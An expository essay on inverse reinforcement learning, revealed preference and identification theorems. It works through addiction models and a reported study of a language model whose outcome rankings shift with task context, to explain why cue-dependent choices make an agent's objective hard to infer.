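# Inferring objectives from behaviour that depends on cue-triggered states

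## Objectives, choices and cue-triggered states

Inverse reinforcement learning and preference learning methods infer what an agent wants from what it does. The agent can be a person whose aims a machine has to learn, or an AI system whose aims people would like to know. Both kinds of method need a regular connection between the agent's aims and its choices. That connection is hard to identify when the agent chooses differently depending on whether a cue is present.

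In *Plain cigarette packs do not exert Pavlovian to instrumental transfer of control* (Hogarth, Maynard and Munafò, 2014), adult smokers pressed one key to earn points towards cigarettes and another to earn points towards chocolate. Each key earned points half the time. The experimenters then stopped displaying the winnings and showed a picture before some of the choices. In the first experiment, with 23 smokers, the tobacco key took 49.1% of presses when there was no picture and 56.7% when the picture was of a branded cigarette pack, although the picture had no bearing on what either key earned. The group's majority choice reversed, but these are group averages, and 49.1% is too close to half to show that anyone really preferred the chocolate. Over both experiments (the second had 121 smokers), the figures were 52% and 62%, a slightly larger shift, but with tobacco the majority choice both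 with and without the picture.

The example from language models involves weightier options. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 50, and varied the deployment context, meaning the task in which the choice came up. When the task was writing a school essay, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI system from replicating and modifying itself above averting one preventable death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions when writing a vlog script, and for none when writing a news article or a Reddit post or when there was no stated task. The ranks come from a statistical fit to 24,500 choices per context, so a change in which outcome ranks higher does not necessarily mean that the majority of the model's direct choices between the two changed.

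Both cases involve two orderings of the same options. Which ordering, if either, is the agent's objective, and could an observer tell from the agent's choices alone?

### Revealed preference and the weak axiom

The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the idea of revealed preference in 1938. An observer who cannot see what a shopper wants can infer it from what the shopper buys and what else was on the shelf. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) starts from a version in which an agent reveals a strict preference for x over y by choosing x, and not y, from the set {x, y}.

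Such observations must be consistent to give a ranking. The usual condition is the weak axiom of revealed preference, which requires that an agent that chooses x from a set containing y never chooses y over x from another set containing both. Someone who orders tea from a menu of tea and coffee, but coffee when juice is added, violates the axiom. If an agent satisfies it over every finite set of options, its choices determine a single complete and transitive ranking, and it always chooses the highest-ranked option available. An observer who has seen the agent choose between pairs can then predict its choices from larger sets.

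A cue upsets this because the agent can choose differently from the same pair of options depending on whether the cue is present. Bernheim and Rangel write a choice situation as (X, d), where X is the set of options and d is an ancillary condition, a feature of the situation that may affect choice but that the analyst treats as irrelevant to the value of the options. A "choice reversal" occurs when the agent chooses differently from the same X under two values of d.

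Describing the options more finely would remove the inconsistency. A cigarette chosen in front of a branded pack and one chosen in front of a blank screen would be different goods, and nobody has to rank them the same way. Bernheim and Rangel reply that if the analyst carries this through, each option appears in only one situation and past choices offer no guidance. They test whether a feature belongs to the option by asking if it stays the same when somebody else makes the decision. A car's colour is the same whoever picks the car, so colour belongs to the option. "Chosen by the smoker while looking at a pack" is no longer true when somebody else chooses, so it belongs to the circumstances. They treat hunger as part of the option, since a meal does something different for a hungry person. They concede that other analysts may draw the line between options and circumstances elsewhere, and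 a fair part of the disagreement about cues is about where to draw it.

### Rewards, policies and noisy choosers

The weak axiom deals with one choice at a time. For behaviour that unfolds over time, the standard framework is the Markov decision process, which Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identify as the common ground between econometrics and machine learning. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. It also has a reward function r(s, a) for the immediate payoff of action a in state s, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent's problem is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. For a smoker, the state might include the hours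 since the last cigarette and whether a shop is nearby, and the actions might be to buy or to walk on.

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and finds a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Ng and Russell introduced in 2000, starts with observed behaviour in a known environment and looks for a reward function that would explain it. A typical procedure proposes a reward function, computes the policy it would produce, compares that policy with the observed behaviour, adjusts the proposal and repeats. The largest application that Rawat and Rust know of fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and improved overall route quality by 16 to 24%. A reward function still applies on roads that no driver in the data has used, whereas a policy copied from the drivers, though simpler to obtain, gives little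 help there. However, several reward functions usually explain the same behaviour, even when no cues are involved.

Preference learning fits a utility or reward function to comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chat models, people compare pairs of outputs, and developers fit a reward model to their verdicts and use it to train the chat model. The agents under study there are the human raters, whereas Trhlik and colleagues study a model by fitting utilities to the choices of Claude Sonnet 4.6.

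Neither people nor language models give the same answer every time, so the methods need an account of noise. Most of them use the Boltzmann, or logit, chooser:

P(a) = exp(β R(a)) / Σ_b exp(β R(b))

Here R(a) is the reward of option a, and the sum runs over all the options on offer. With two options this becomes

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β [R(x) − R(y)])).

In a Markov decision process, the long-run value of an action replaces R(a). This value is the action's immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. Choice is completely random when the rationality parameter β is 0, and it approaches perfect optimisation as β grows without limit (*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, 2024). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the two-option case is the Bradley–Terry model from statistics. It also notes that the formula assumes Luce's choice axiom,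 under which the odds between two options do not depend on the other options available.

There are two explanations for the noise in an agent's choices. In the one economists favour, which Rawat and Rust derive in full, the agent always takes the best option, but its reward includes momentary shocks that it feels and the observer cannot see. If those shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, the choices the observer sees have logit probabilities. In the other explanation, the agent falls short of the best option. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) assumes only that the agent's expected reward is satisfactory and takes the most random distribution of choices compatible with that. This gives the same formula, with a lower β for an agent that tolerates a larger shortfall. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) likewise treats Boltzmann choice as a model of an inability to optimise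 the true reward. Because both explanations lead to the same formula, fitting it to data cannot show whether the agent is choosing optimally or making errors.

If we treat the smokers as one chooser, β[R(tobacco) − R(chocolate)] in the formula is the log odds of choosing tobacco over chocolate. This is about −0.04 with no picture and about 0.27 with the branded pack. An analyst who had equal numbers of both kinds of trial but did not record the pictures would get about 0.12, which does not describe the smokers in either condition.

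Noise alone cannot produce a true reversal, because as long as β is not negative, the chooser picks the option with the higher reward at least half the time. The smokers' data do not quite establish a reversal, since a chooser who mildly prefers tobacco throughout, and becomes more decisive when a pack is on the screen, would fit the figures about as well. Analysts normally hold β fixed, but *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes varying it to give less weight to comparisons with lower expected fidelity to the true reward. That could also help with cues if the analyst already knows which choices to trust.

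### Cues and considered evaluation

Here, a cue is a feature of the situation that changes the agent's state without changing what the options lead to. The branded pack is a cue because the keys earned the same points with or without it. A cue-triggered state is the resulting temporary condition, in which the agent chooses differently. This might be a craving in a smoker, and in a language model it would be whatever internal activity the surrounding task produces.

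The agent's considered evaluation is how it ranks the options when it is informed, reflective and not under the cue's influence. The closest concept in the economics of addiction is the "cold" mode described in *Addiction and Cue-Conditioned Cognitive Processes* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2002). A person in the cold mode considers every alternative and every consequence, while a person in the "hot" mode always takes the drug.

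This evaluation is easier to define than to find. Some would say that people choose better at a distance, when they are cooler, while others hold that people appreciate a reward properly only in the moment and over-intellectualise it from afar. Bernheim and Rangel set out both positions and conclude that choice patterns cannot settle the matter. For language models, the obvious candidate is the bare question with no task around it, but this seems to be another context. Trhlik and colleagues found that this neutral condition was the second most divergent of their five framings, after Reddit, and that it drew out its own formal, essay-like register.

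### Three readings of a reversal

Suppose an observer has established that a cue reverses a choice. The cue may have caused a mistake, it may have changed what the agent wants, or it may have carried information about the options. For the smokers one can write all three into a single line:

log-odds of tobacco = β[q_T u_T − q_C u_C] + b

The u terms are how much the smoker values the cigarettes and the chocolate, the q terms are the smoker's estimates of the chance that each key produces a reward, and b is a bias towards the tobacco key that is independent of both. The simplest kind of mistake acts through b, a change in wants through u, and information through q. The key presses show only the total, so any one of the three can explain the whole rise from −0.04 to 0.27.

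Bernheim and Rangel defend the mistake reading for addiction. In Bernheim and Rangel (2002), in *Addiction, Cognition, and the Visceral Brain*, the claim is that cues alter how the brain characterises the decision and leave the underlying preferences alone. The person overlooks an alternative, or a consequence, and so takes something other than what he would most prefer if he considered everything. Bernheim and Rangel (2004), in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, make it a premise that use among addicts is frequently a mistake, and that addicts understand this weakness and manage it. Some drinkers, for example, take disulfiram, a drug that makes alcohol unpleasant. That looks like someone guarding against his own errors. But a drinker who expected to have different wants tonight, and sided with this morning's, would take the pill too. A better piece of evidence in their 2002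 working paper is that a recovering addict in the grip of a craving is less likely to use, at least for a while, if somebody reminds him of consequences he already knows about. He learns nothing new, so his attention must have been doing some of the work. (One could insist that the reminder is itself a cue that changes what he wants, and it is not obvious how to refute this.)

On the changed-wants reading, the agent chooses correctly by the standards of its current state. Bernheim and Rangel mention David Laibson's 2001 model of addiction as one in which utility depends on the state, and object that theories of this type cannot account for addicts who call their own current choice a mistake. George Loewenstein's models only partly fit this reading. In them, the person in the hot state does maximise a utility function, but Bernheim and Rangel describe that function as "false". Calling it false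 is a judgement about which state should have authority, and that judgement cannot be read off the behaviour.

Experiments support the information reading even for a picture of a cigarette pack, where it sounds far-fetched. Hogarth and colleagues review earlier experiments in which the effect of reward cues on choice was associated with people's belief that the cue signalled which key was more likely to be rewarded. The effect disappeared when the experimenters told them that it did not, which suggests that the cue acts through q. If it acted only through q, however, the effect should be weaker in someone who has just smoked, because q_T then multiplies a smaller u_T. Other experiments in the same review found that neither satiety nor health warnings nor nicotine replacement altered the effect. It behaves like a belief when people receive instructions, but like a push that does not depend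 on value when tobacco loses its value, which Hogarth and colleagues call paradoxical. And since the belief was wrong, the information reading here overlaps with the mistake reading. The three readings are useful as questions to put to an experiment, but a real cue may fit more than one.

Less is known about Claude Sonnet 4.6. Trhlik and colleagues suggest that different contexts might activate distinct judgement systems acquired in pre-training, which would be close to a change in preferences. But they say they did not separate shifts in the model's preferences from shifts in its inference about what the user expects. For instance, a model might infer that a school essay calls for caution about self-modifying AI, while its ranking of the outcomes may be unchanged.

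### What explains an agent and what is good for it

People often conflate the question of which objective best explains and predicts what the agent does with the question of which ranking should count as the agent's good.

Much applied work uses the same objective to predict an agent's choices and to decide how to act on the agent's behalf, which is tempting when the agent satisfies the weak axiom. Rawat and Rust observe that econometricians recover preferences largely to evaluate policies and their effect on welfare, while IRL researchers recover them to train machines on expert demonstrations. Both groups start by assuming that the people in the data maximise their own reward. When a cue reverses choices, prediction and assistance can require different objectives. The best predictive model of a smoker will include the effect of the branded pack, because without it the model gets purchases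 wrong. It does not follow that an assistant shopping for the smoker should buy more cigarettes whenever a pack is in view. The smoker's considered evaluation might be the right guide for the assistant but a poor predictor of what the smoker will buy.

Economists disagree about how choice bears on the second question even for people. On one view, which Bernheim and Rangel describe and reject, choices matter because they reveal true objectives, so an analyst facing a reversal has to decide which choices reveal them. Bernheim and Rangel instead define welfare in terms of choice itself, with no underlying objective to uncover. Their criterion ranks x above y only if the person never chooses y while x is available, so it would not rank cigarettes and chocolate for a smoker who sometimes chooses one and sometimes the other when both are available. Bernheim, writing alone, argues that the rival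 approaches, which infer well-being from choices or try to measure it directly, face serious conceptual difficulties. Whichever view one takes, excluding a cued choice requires a normative assumption about which choices are mistakes, and that assumption cannot be derived from the choices themselves.

The explanatory question applies to an AI system as it does to a smoker, and it matters in practice. Trhlik and colleagues warn that evidence of safety gathered under one framing may not hold under another. The question about the agent's good applies to an AI system only if the system has interests, and it is not known whether any AI system does.

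## The cue-triggered choice model and what a standard estimator makes of it

Bernheim and Rangel's 2004 model of addiction formalizes the view that cues cause mistakes. The agent is a person, and the observer could be an economist or a machine that fits a reward function to the person's choices. Since the model specifies what the person wants and when he acts against it, we can use it to generate choices, run a standard estimator on them, and compare the estimated objective with the one that generated the choices.

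Bernheim and Rangel start from three premises: addicts often use drugs by mistake, experience with a drug makes a person sensitive to cues that trigger mistaken use, and addicts try to manage this weakness. Some of the evidence on cues comes from changes of surroundings. Veterans who were addicted to heroin or opium at the end of the Vietnam War relapsed much less than other young male addicts of the period, and Bernheim and Rangel think it plausible that the veterans met fewer familiar triggers at home. The premise about self-management matters most to an observer, because a person who foresees his own mistakes will take visible steps to avoid them.

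### How the model works

Time is divided into periods, and the person enters each one in an addictive state s, a number from 0 to S that summarises his history with the drug. State 0 means he has never used it. Using the drug moves him up one state, until he reaches S. Abstaining moves him down one, but never below 1, so a former user cannot get back to 0.

He makes two decisions in each period. The first is a choice of lifestyle, which he always makes in cold mode. "Exposure" might mean going to a party where the drug is around. "Avoidance", which he enjoys less, might mean staying at home to read or going to an Alcoholics Anonymous meeting. "Rehabilitation" means checking into a residential clinic, where he cannot get the drug. He enjoys it no more than avoidance and may have to pay for it.

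He then encounters random cues, which put him in hot mode with probability h. This probability is higher under exposure than under avoidance. It rises or stays the same as his addictive state increases, and it is zero for someone who has never used the drug. In cold mode he decides whether to use, taking into account that using now may bring on more hot modes later. In hot mode he always uses, unless he is in the clinic.

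The model does not specify what the person overlooks in hot mode, and Bernheim and Rangel say the mechanism is unimportant for their purposes. The key assumption is that his payoffs are the same in both modes, so the drug gives him as much pleasure in hot mode as in cold, and he discounts the future at the same rate. They allow that real cues may also change tastes, but leave this out to study the mistakes in isolation.

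In the notation of Bernheim and Rangel, slightly simplified, the value of entering a period in state s is

V(s) = max { u + σb + δ[(1 − σ)V(s⁻) + σV(s⁺)] }

The person chooses the plan with the highest value, where a plan combines a lifestyle with a cold-mode intention to use or abstain. Here u is the payoff from the lifestyle without the drug, b is the extra immediate payoff from using, and δ is the discount factor. The states s⁻ and s⁺ follow abstaining and using, respectively. The overall probability that he uses under the plan is σ, which equals 1 if he means to use, h if he means to abstain, and 0 in the clinic. Each state's value depends on its neighbours' values, so one has to solve for all of them together, as in any dynamic programming problem. If h is zero in every state, the model reduces to the standard model of a rational consumer.

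Suppose, for illustration, that an evening out is worth 6 to the person, an evening at home 4, and the clinic 0 after its fee. Using the drug adds 3 immediately. The probability of hot mode is 0.5 if he goes out and 0.2 if he stays at home. Let D = δ[V(s⁻) − V(s⁺)] be the future loss from using once, and treat it as fixed for the evening.

| Plan | Probability of using | Expected payoff | Best when D is |
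|---|---|---|---|
| Go out and use | 1 | 9 − D | below 3 |
| Go out, intending to abstain | 0.5 | 7.5 − 0.5D | between 3 and 9.7 |
| Stay at home, intending to abstain | 0.2 | 4.6 − 0.2D | between 9.7 and 23 |
| Enter the clinic | 0 | 0 | above 23 |

(Payoffs here leave out the value of continuing after abstinence, which is common to all four plans. Staying at home with the intention of using is never best, since someone who plans to use gains nothing by avoiding cues.)

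Bernheim and Rangel call going out with the intention of abstaining "half-hearted abstention". Half the time this person takes a drug that he had resolved not to take, and he does little about it because prevention is too burdensome. An observer who sees only how often he uses would take him for someone with a moderate liking for the drug. But the person who goes out and uses every time may be making no mistake. He makes the same choice in the hot and cold states, so there is no reversal to detect. Bernheim and Rangel prove that continual use is optimal for a person exactly when it would be optimal for someone with the same payoffs who could not be affected by cues.

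Even cold choices reflect expectations as well as tastes. In the model, a higher probability of hot mode in the later stages of addiction makes people less inclined to use at the earlier stages. Two novices who would enjoy the drug equally may therefore choose differently because one of them expects to lose control. To infer their tastes, even an observer who could isolate their cold choices would need to know what each of them expected.

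### Theories in which the cue changes tastes

In David Laibson's 2001 model, as Pennesi (2020) summarises it in *A foundation for cue-triggered behavior*, a random cue either appears or does not in each period. Each cue has its own "compensatory process", a kind of habit that is active only when that cue occurs. The person's utility depends on his action and on the active process. Repeatedly pairing a cue with an action makes the two complements, so someone who always smokes with coffee comes to value a cigarette more when there is coffee.

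George Loewenstein studies visceral factors such as hunger and craving. Bernheim and Rangel associate him with both the hot and cold modes and models of "projection bias", in which people wrongly assume that their future preferences will resemble their present ones. Someone who has just eaten underestimates how hungry he will be tonight. A smoker with this bias would not anticipate his next craving, which considerably affects what an observer can learn.

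A person whose tastes change under a cue and a person whose attention fails under it can leave the same record of use. Bernheim and Rangel look for the difference in what people do before the cue. If cravings are unpleasant, a person with changing tastes has a reason to avoid cues, but no reason to remove his own options. Bernheim and Rangel point out that he would find a clinic more attractive if it gave him the drug on request whenever he had a craving. Yet addicts check into locked clinics expecting to have cravings and wanting to be unable to act on them. This is good evidence against the simplest changed-tastes model, but it does not rule out every theory in which people make no mistakes. Bernheim and Rangel grant that someone who knows he overweights the present would also restrict his options in advance.

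Pennesi's own model keeps the hot and cold selves but lets both of them take part in the decision. If θ is the intensity of a cue, running from 0 (absent) to 1 (as strong as a person can perceive), the utility that governs choice is

u_θ = (1 − φ(θ))u + φ(θ)v

where u is the cold self's utility, v is the hot self's, and φ turns the intensity of the cue into the hot self's share of the decision. Pennesi's example is a choice between a new energy drink and a traditional caffeinated one. The cold self values them at 0 and 0.5, and the hot self at 1 and 0.5. If φ(θ) = θ, the person switches to the energy drink once the advertisement's intensity passes 0.5. Someone with the same two selves but φ(θ) = √θ switches at 0.25. An advertisement of intensity 0.3 therefore sells the drink to the second person and not the first, though they have identical tastes, hot and cold.

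Pennesi notes that if the hot self's share jumps from 0 to 1 at some threshold, the result is close to a single period of Bernheim and Rangel's model. The interpretation still differs, because Pennesi's hot self has its own preferences, whereas a person in Bernheim and Rangel's hot mode keeps the same preferences but fails to act on them.

### Pooling hot and cold choices

Suppose an observer fits the standard logit formula to a cue-triggered chooser without recording the cue. The person chooses between A (abstaining, say) and B (using). In cold mode the person prefers A to B by 1 unit, with β set to 1, so they pick A 73.1% of the time. With probability h the person is in hot mode and always picks B. Bernheim and Rangel's person makes no errors in cold mode, but this example includes some noise because the usual estimators assume it.

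Across all choices, the share of A is (1 − h) × 0.731. The estimator treats the log odds of this share as the difference in value between A and B.

| Probability of hot mode, h | Share of choices that are A | Inferred gap (A minus B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 58.5% | 0.34 |
| 0.316 | 50.0% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 36.6% | −0.55 |

The person's cold preference is the same in every row. At h = 0.2 the estimator ranks A and B correctly but misestimates the strength of the preference. At h = 0.316 the person appears indifferent, and at higher values of h the estimator ranks B above A.

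Collecting more data does not help, because the estimates converge on these figures. With a thousand choices at h = 0.5, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.68 to −0.42, so the observer would be confident that the person prefers B. A stronger cold preference does not help much either. If the true gap is g, the estimator's odds for A are

(1 − h)eᵍ / (1 + heᵍ)

and however large g becomes, these odds cannot exceed (1 − h)/h. At h = 0.2 the inferred gap therefore never gets above 1.39. At h = 0.5 it never gets above zero, so a person who in cold mode would do almost anything to avoid B still comes out as, at best, indifferent to it. The error is largest for the people who have most to lose.

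A more flexible noise parameter would partly solve the problem at h = 0.2, where a gap of 1 with β = 0.34 fits the data as well as any other values. An observer who adopted these values would rank the options correctly but wrongly think the person was uniformly careless. At h = 0.5, no positive β reconciles the data with a preference for A.

With more than two options, the hot mode distorts only the odds that involve B. If a third option C is on the menu, the hot mode reduces choices of A and C by the same proportion, so the odds between those two stay correct. But if C is worth exactly as much as A, then at h = 0.2 adding it to the menu lowers the odds of A over B from 1.41 to 1.04, which violates Luce's choice axiom. An observer who tested the axiom would find that something was wrong with the model, but couldn't conclude that a hot mode was the cause, because the odds would also fall if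 A and C were close substitutes, like two brands of the same drink.

Pooling also distorts comparisons between people. Suppose two people have the same cold preference, but one lives above a bar and is in hot mode half the time, while the other is in hot mode a fifth of the time. The estimator assigns them opposite tastes. Pennesi warns of the converse error, mistaking a difference in tastes for a difference in susceptibility. According to a well-known estimate, teenagers are three times as responsive to cigarette advertising as adults. Pennesi shows that this comparison is valid only if teenagers and adults have the same hot and cold preferences. Otherwise, the teenagers may have hot selves that like cigarettes more, but give those selves no more weight than adults do.

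### Recording the cue

The obvious remedy is to record the cue and analyse the two sets of choices separately. Suppose first that the cue perfectly indicates the mode. The cold choices give a gap of 1 in favour of A. A never appears in the hot choices, so the estimated gap in favour of B grows without limit. The observer has two rankings and can predict the person's choices well.

An observer can't tell from the two sets of choices alone which ranking is the objective. Consistency usually indicates a strong preference, and an observer who relied on it would choose the hot ranking, because the person always picks B in hot mode but wavers in cold mode. Bernheim and Rangel would say that the hot choices express no preference at all, while Laibson's theory treats them as what the person wants at that moment, and the data are consistent with both views.

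In practice, cues are also imperfect signs of which mode a person is in. In the model, someone who has ever used the drug can enter hot mode even while avoiding cues. Bernheim and Rangel mention triggers as slight as a smell or a television commercial, some of which the person may not notice. Suppose a recorded cue triggers hot mode 60% of the time, and unrecorded cues trigger it 5% of the time when the recorded cue is absent. The estimator then gives a gap of −0.88 with the recorded cue and 0.82 without it. The signs are right, but neither estimate matches the person's gap in either mode.

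Pennesi identifies more by using the intensity of the cue. If an observer can rank cues from weak to strong and sees choices at each level, then under the model's restrictions the data determine the cold self's preferences, the hot self's preferences and the effect of the cue on their relative weight. They do not determine which utility should guide policy, and Pennesi offers two candidates, the cold self's utility and the combined utility that the person acts on. An advertisement that pushes someone towards the hot state always does harm by the cold self's standard, but may not by the combined standard.

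### Paying to avoid the cue

A person who anticipates hot mode will also make choices about which situations to be in. Return to the person who enters hot mode with probability 0.5 if he goes out and 0.2 if he stays at home, and suppose he gives up 2 units of enjoyment to stay at home. Let L be his net loss from using once, so that L = D − b, the future cost minus the immediate benefit. Staying at home reduces his expected loss by (0.5 − 0.2)L. It is worth the price only if

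0.3L ≥ 2, so L ≥ 6.7.

This is the same cut-off as in the table of plans, where D had to reach 9.7 and b was 3. More generally, the loss is at least the price paid divided by the reduction in h. Bernheim and Rangel's threshold also allows for the drug giving more pleasure at a party than at home, and it reduces to this ratio when the pleasure is the same. A refusal to stay at home at a price of 3 would also show that L is at most 10.

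At h = 0.5 the pooled estimate indicated that the person preferred B, but someone who preferred B would not pay to make B less likely. The avoidance choice therefore gives the observer a reason to distrust the estimate, and it measures the loss in the same units as the price.

The person in the pooled example, with a cold gap of 1, would not give up 2 units to protect a single choice. That person loses between 0.7 and 1.3 units per choice by being in hot mode, depending on whether the noise in the cold choices is error or passing taste, so cutting h by 0.3 would save at most 0.4 units. If someone does give up 2 units, the observer has to know whether that person has more at stake or is protecting several choices at once.

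The inference also requires that the person foresees his hot mode, because his choice depends on the reduction in h that he expects rather than the actual reduction. If he believes that staying at home cuts the probability by only 0.1, then paying 2 implies a loss of at least 20. If he believes that it cuts the probability from 0.8 to 0.2, the implied loss is at least 3.3.

A wholly naive person expects to stay in cold mode and pays nothing, even if his loss from using is 100. An observer who saw him decline to pay 0.01 and assumed that he had foresight would conclude that his loss was below 0.04. The same problem arises with people who have projection bias or who overweight the present without realising it. Bernheim and Rangel note that neither bias can explain why anyone would bind himself in advance. Failing to pay to avoid a cue is therefore poor evidence that a person has no loss from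 using, though paying can be good evidence that he has one.

An observer who uses avoidance to decide which choices to trust must already trust the avoidance choice itself, which requires that the person made it in cold mode. If the same person, while craving, pays 2 to leave home for a bar and so raises h from 0.2 to 0.5, the observer would conclude by the same arithmetic that using is worth at least 6.7 to him. Bernheim and Rangel exclude this case by assuming that every period begins in cold mode and that people choose their lifestyle then. This simplification is reasonable for someone planning a month, but less so for someone deciding at six in the evening where to have dinner.

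Finally, hot mode must harm the person only through their choices. If a craving is itself unpleasant, part of the payment is for relief from the craving. For example, if each hot mode causes discomfort equivalent to a loss of 5, a payment of 2 to reduce the probability of hot mode by 0.3 implies a loss of only 1.7 from the choice itself.

The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer take this idea further. In their theory, as Bernheim and Rangel (2005) describe it in *Behavioral Public Economics*, tempting options reduce well-being simply by being available. A person may then pay to remove an option that he would never have taken, or one that he would have been right to take. His payment measures the burden of temptation and need not involve any mistake. Bernheim and Rangel reply in their 2002 working paper that this explains commitment only if removing the option also suppresses the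 craving, which they doubt because addicts enter clinics expecting cravings. How far cravings subside when the drug is out of reach is a factual question, and we can't settle it from a person's decision to enter a clinic.

### What choices alone cannot show

Bernheim and Rangel concede that, without additional assumptions, nobody can disprove the hypothesis that people prefer what they choose by examining their choices alone. This holds even when someone pays to stay at home to avoid cues, since that is also a choice, and an analyst can always add a dislike of cues or of temptation to the person's preferences. They conclude that any case for overriding some of a person's choices has to rely on other evidence, which they look for in neuroscience. A later theorem about inverse reinforcement learning establishes a similar result for planners in general.

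*From neuroscience to public policy* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2005) describes a basic forecasting mechanism in the brain that learns which actions tend to bring short-term rewards in which conditions. It is fast and inflexible, and people experience its output as gut feeling. Slower reasoning can sometimes override it. With ordinary goods, the mechanism learns from the enjoyment that follows a choice. Bernheim and Rangel argue that addictive drugs also affect decision processes directly, so the pull towards a drug need not match the pleasure it gives. Neuroscientists call the two "wanting" and "liking". The distinction is based partly on the finding that rats with impaired dopamine transmission still react normally to sweet and bitter tastes.

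This evidence makes the mistake reading more credible than the choices alone could, because it is hard to see why someone should defer to a pull that tracks neither enjoyment nor reflection. But Bernheim and Rangel infer a mistake from the neuroscience by equating a person's preferences with liking, and neither brain scans nor choices can establish that the two are the same. A person might reflectively want something that brings no pleasure, such as finishing a marathon. Bernheim and Rangel's welfare standard, which follows the cold-mode ranking, depends on a judgement about what counts as a person's preferences.

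Bernheim and Rangel recognise that if analysts may call drug use contrary to someone's true interests, they could say the same of choices involving literature, religion or sexual orientation. They want a high scientific threshold, based on objective evidence, before anyone uses one model for what people choose and another for what is good for them.

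## What the identification theorems allow

Identification theorems show how far an observer could overcome these difficulties by watching the agent for longer or in more situations. They assume that the observer already knows how the environment works and exactly how the agent behaves in every state, and they establish which reward functions are still possible. The mathematics is the same whether the agent is a person or an AI system.

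### Many rewards fit one rational agent

Suppose first that the agent makes no mistakes. Its policy is optimal if no other action, in any state, would have a higher long-run value. Ng and Russell showed in 2000 that, for a given environment and policy, this condition becomes a set of linear inequalities in the rewards. A whole region of reward functions usually satisfies them. The function that is zero everywhere always does, because every policy is then equally good.

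Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call part of this ambiguity representational and regard that part as largely superficial. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for reaching four states lead to the same behaviour in every possible environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because only the units have changed. Representational ambiguity also covers the zero reward, which no experiment can exclude.

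Amin and Singh call the remaining ambiguity experimental. Two rewards that would lead to different behaviour in some other environment may lead to the same behaviour in the one the observer has seen. A mouse that turns left in a maze could be after the cheese or the water if both are on the left, and the observer can rearrange the maze to tell which. Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can choose freely how actions lead from one state to another can recover the reward as fully as theory permits, using a small (logarithmic) number of environments.

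Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe the ambiguity exactly for an agent whose choices follow the logit formula. Take any function v that assigns a number to each state. Then the reward

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′) | s, a]

produces the observed policy π. Here λ is the inverse of the rationality parameter β, γ is the discount factor, and s′ is the next state. Since the observer can choose v freely, there is one undetermined number per state. With 10 states and 3 actions there are 30 rewards to find but only 20 independent choice probabilities, because the three probabilities in each state must add up to 1.

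The numbers are undetermined because the agent's choices may not show whether it enjoys an option now or looks forward to what comes next. Suppose a man walking home prefers the street with a bakery to the direct one, with log odds of 1 (and λ = 1). He may enjoy that street 1 unit more, or he may care nothing for the street and look forward to a bun worth 1.11 in the next period, which is worth 1 now at a discount factor of 0.9. His choices fit both explanations. An observer could distinguish them by watching a less patient man with the same rewards and a discount factor of 0.5, whose log odds would still be 1 if he enjoys the street but only 0.56 if he looks forward to the bun. The observer could also watch the first man on a day when the man knows the bakery is shut.

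Cao and colleagues prove that this strategy works in general. If two agents share a reward function but differ enough in their discount factors or environments, their two policies together determine the reward up to an added constant. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a condition that an observer can check to see whether the agents differ enough. The two policies impose a system of linear equations on the agents' long-run values, with two unknowns for each state. The observer can identify the reward up to a constant if and only if the system has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. The rank is one less than the number of unknowns because the constant, which is harmless, remains undetermined. In 100 randomly generated cases with 18 states and 5 actions, Rolland and colleagues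 found a rank of 35 every time, as the condition requires.

The theorems require two agents with the same reward, or one agent whose reward stays the same when its environment changes. This is a strong assumption for an agent that responds to cues. Researchers can easily put a language model in many environments by changing the text around the choice. But Trhlik and colleagues found that such changes can alter the model's rankings, so an experiment meant to narrow down the reward may introduce another cue.

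### The economists' anchor, and cues the agent cannot control

Economists reached similar conclusions about dynamic discrete choice, the econometric counterpart of IRL. As Rawat and Rust set out, choice probabilities reveal only differences in long-run value between actions:

λ log[π(a|s) / π(a′|s)] = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)

where Q(s, a) is the long-run value of taking action a in state s. Economists often fill the gap with an "anchor", an action in each state whose reward they take as known. One known reward per state makes up exactly for the one undetermined number per state. For example, Lee and colleagues, in work from 2026 on people who read serial fiction in instalments, set the payoff from leaving the series at zero.

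If the anchor is wrong, the model still fits the observed choices perfectly, so the analyst can't detect the error from them. Rawat and Rust point out that even the reward log π(a|s), which just restates the behaviour, fits perfectly. The error matters when the analyst predicts behaviour in a changed environment or evaluates welfare. Suppose a cue raises a smoker's log odds of smoking by 1. An analyst who assumes that abstaining is always worth 0 will conclude that the cue makes a cigarette 1 unit more enjoyable. But the cue may instead have made abstaining 1 unit more unpleasant and left the value of the cigarette unchanged. Removing the cue would then relieve a discomfort rather than take away a pleasure.

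Another result from Rolland and colleagues implies that more observation will not settle this if the smoker has no influence over the cue. They call a variable exogenous if its next value depends only on its present value, not on the agent's actions or the rest of the state. The wind is one of their examples. They prove that when the state includes such a variable, observing any number of agents is not enough to identify the reward, even up to a constant. Adding an amount that depends only on the wind to the reward of every action does not change behaviour, because the agent can do nothing to get more of it.

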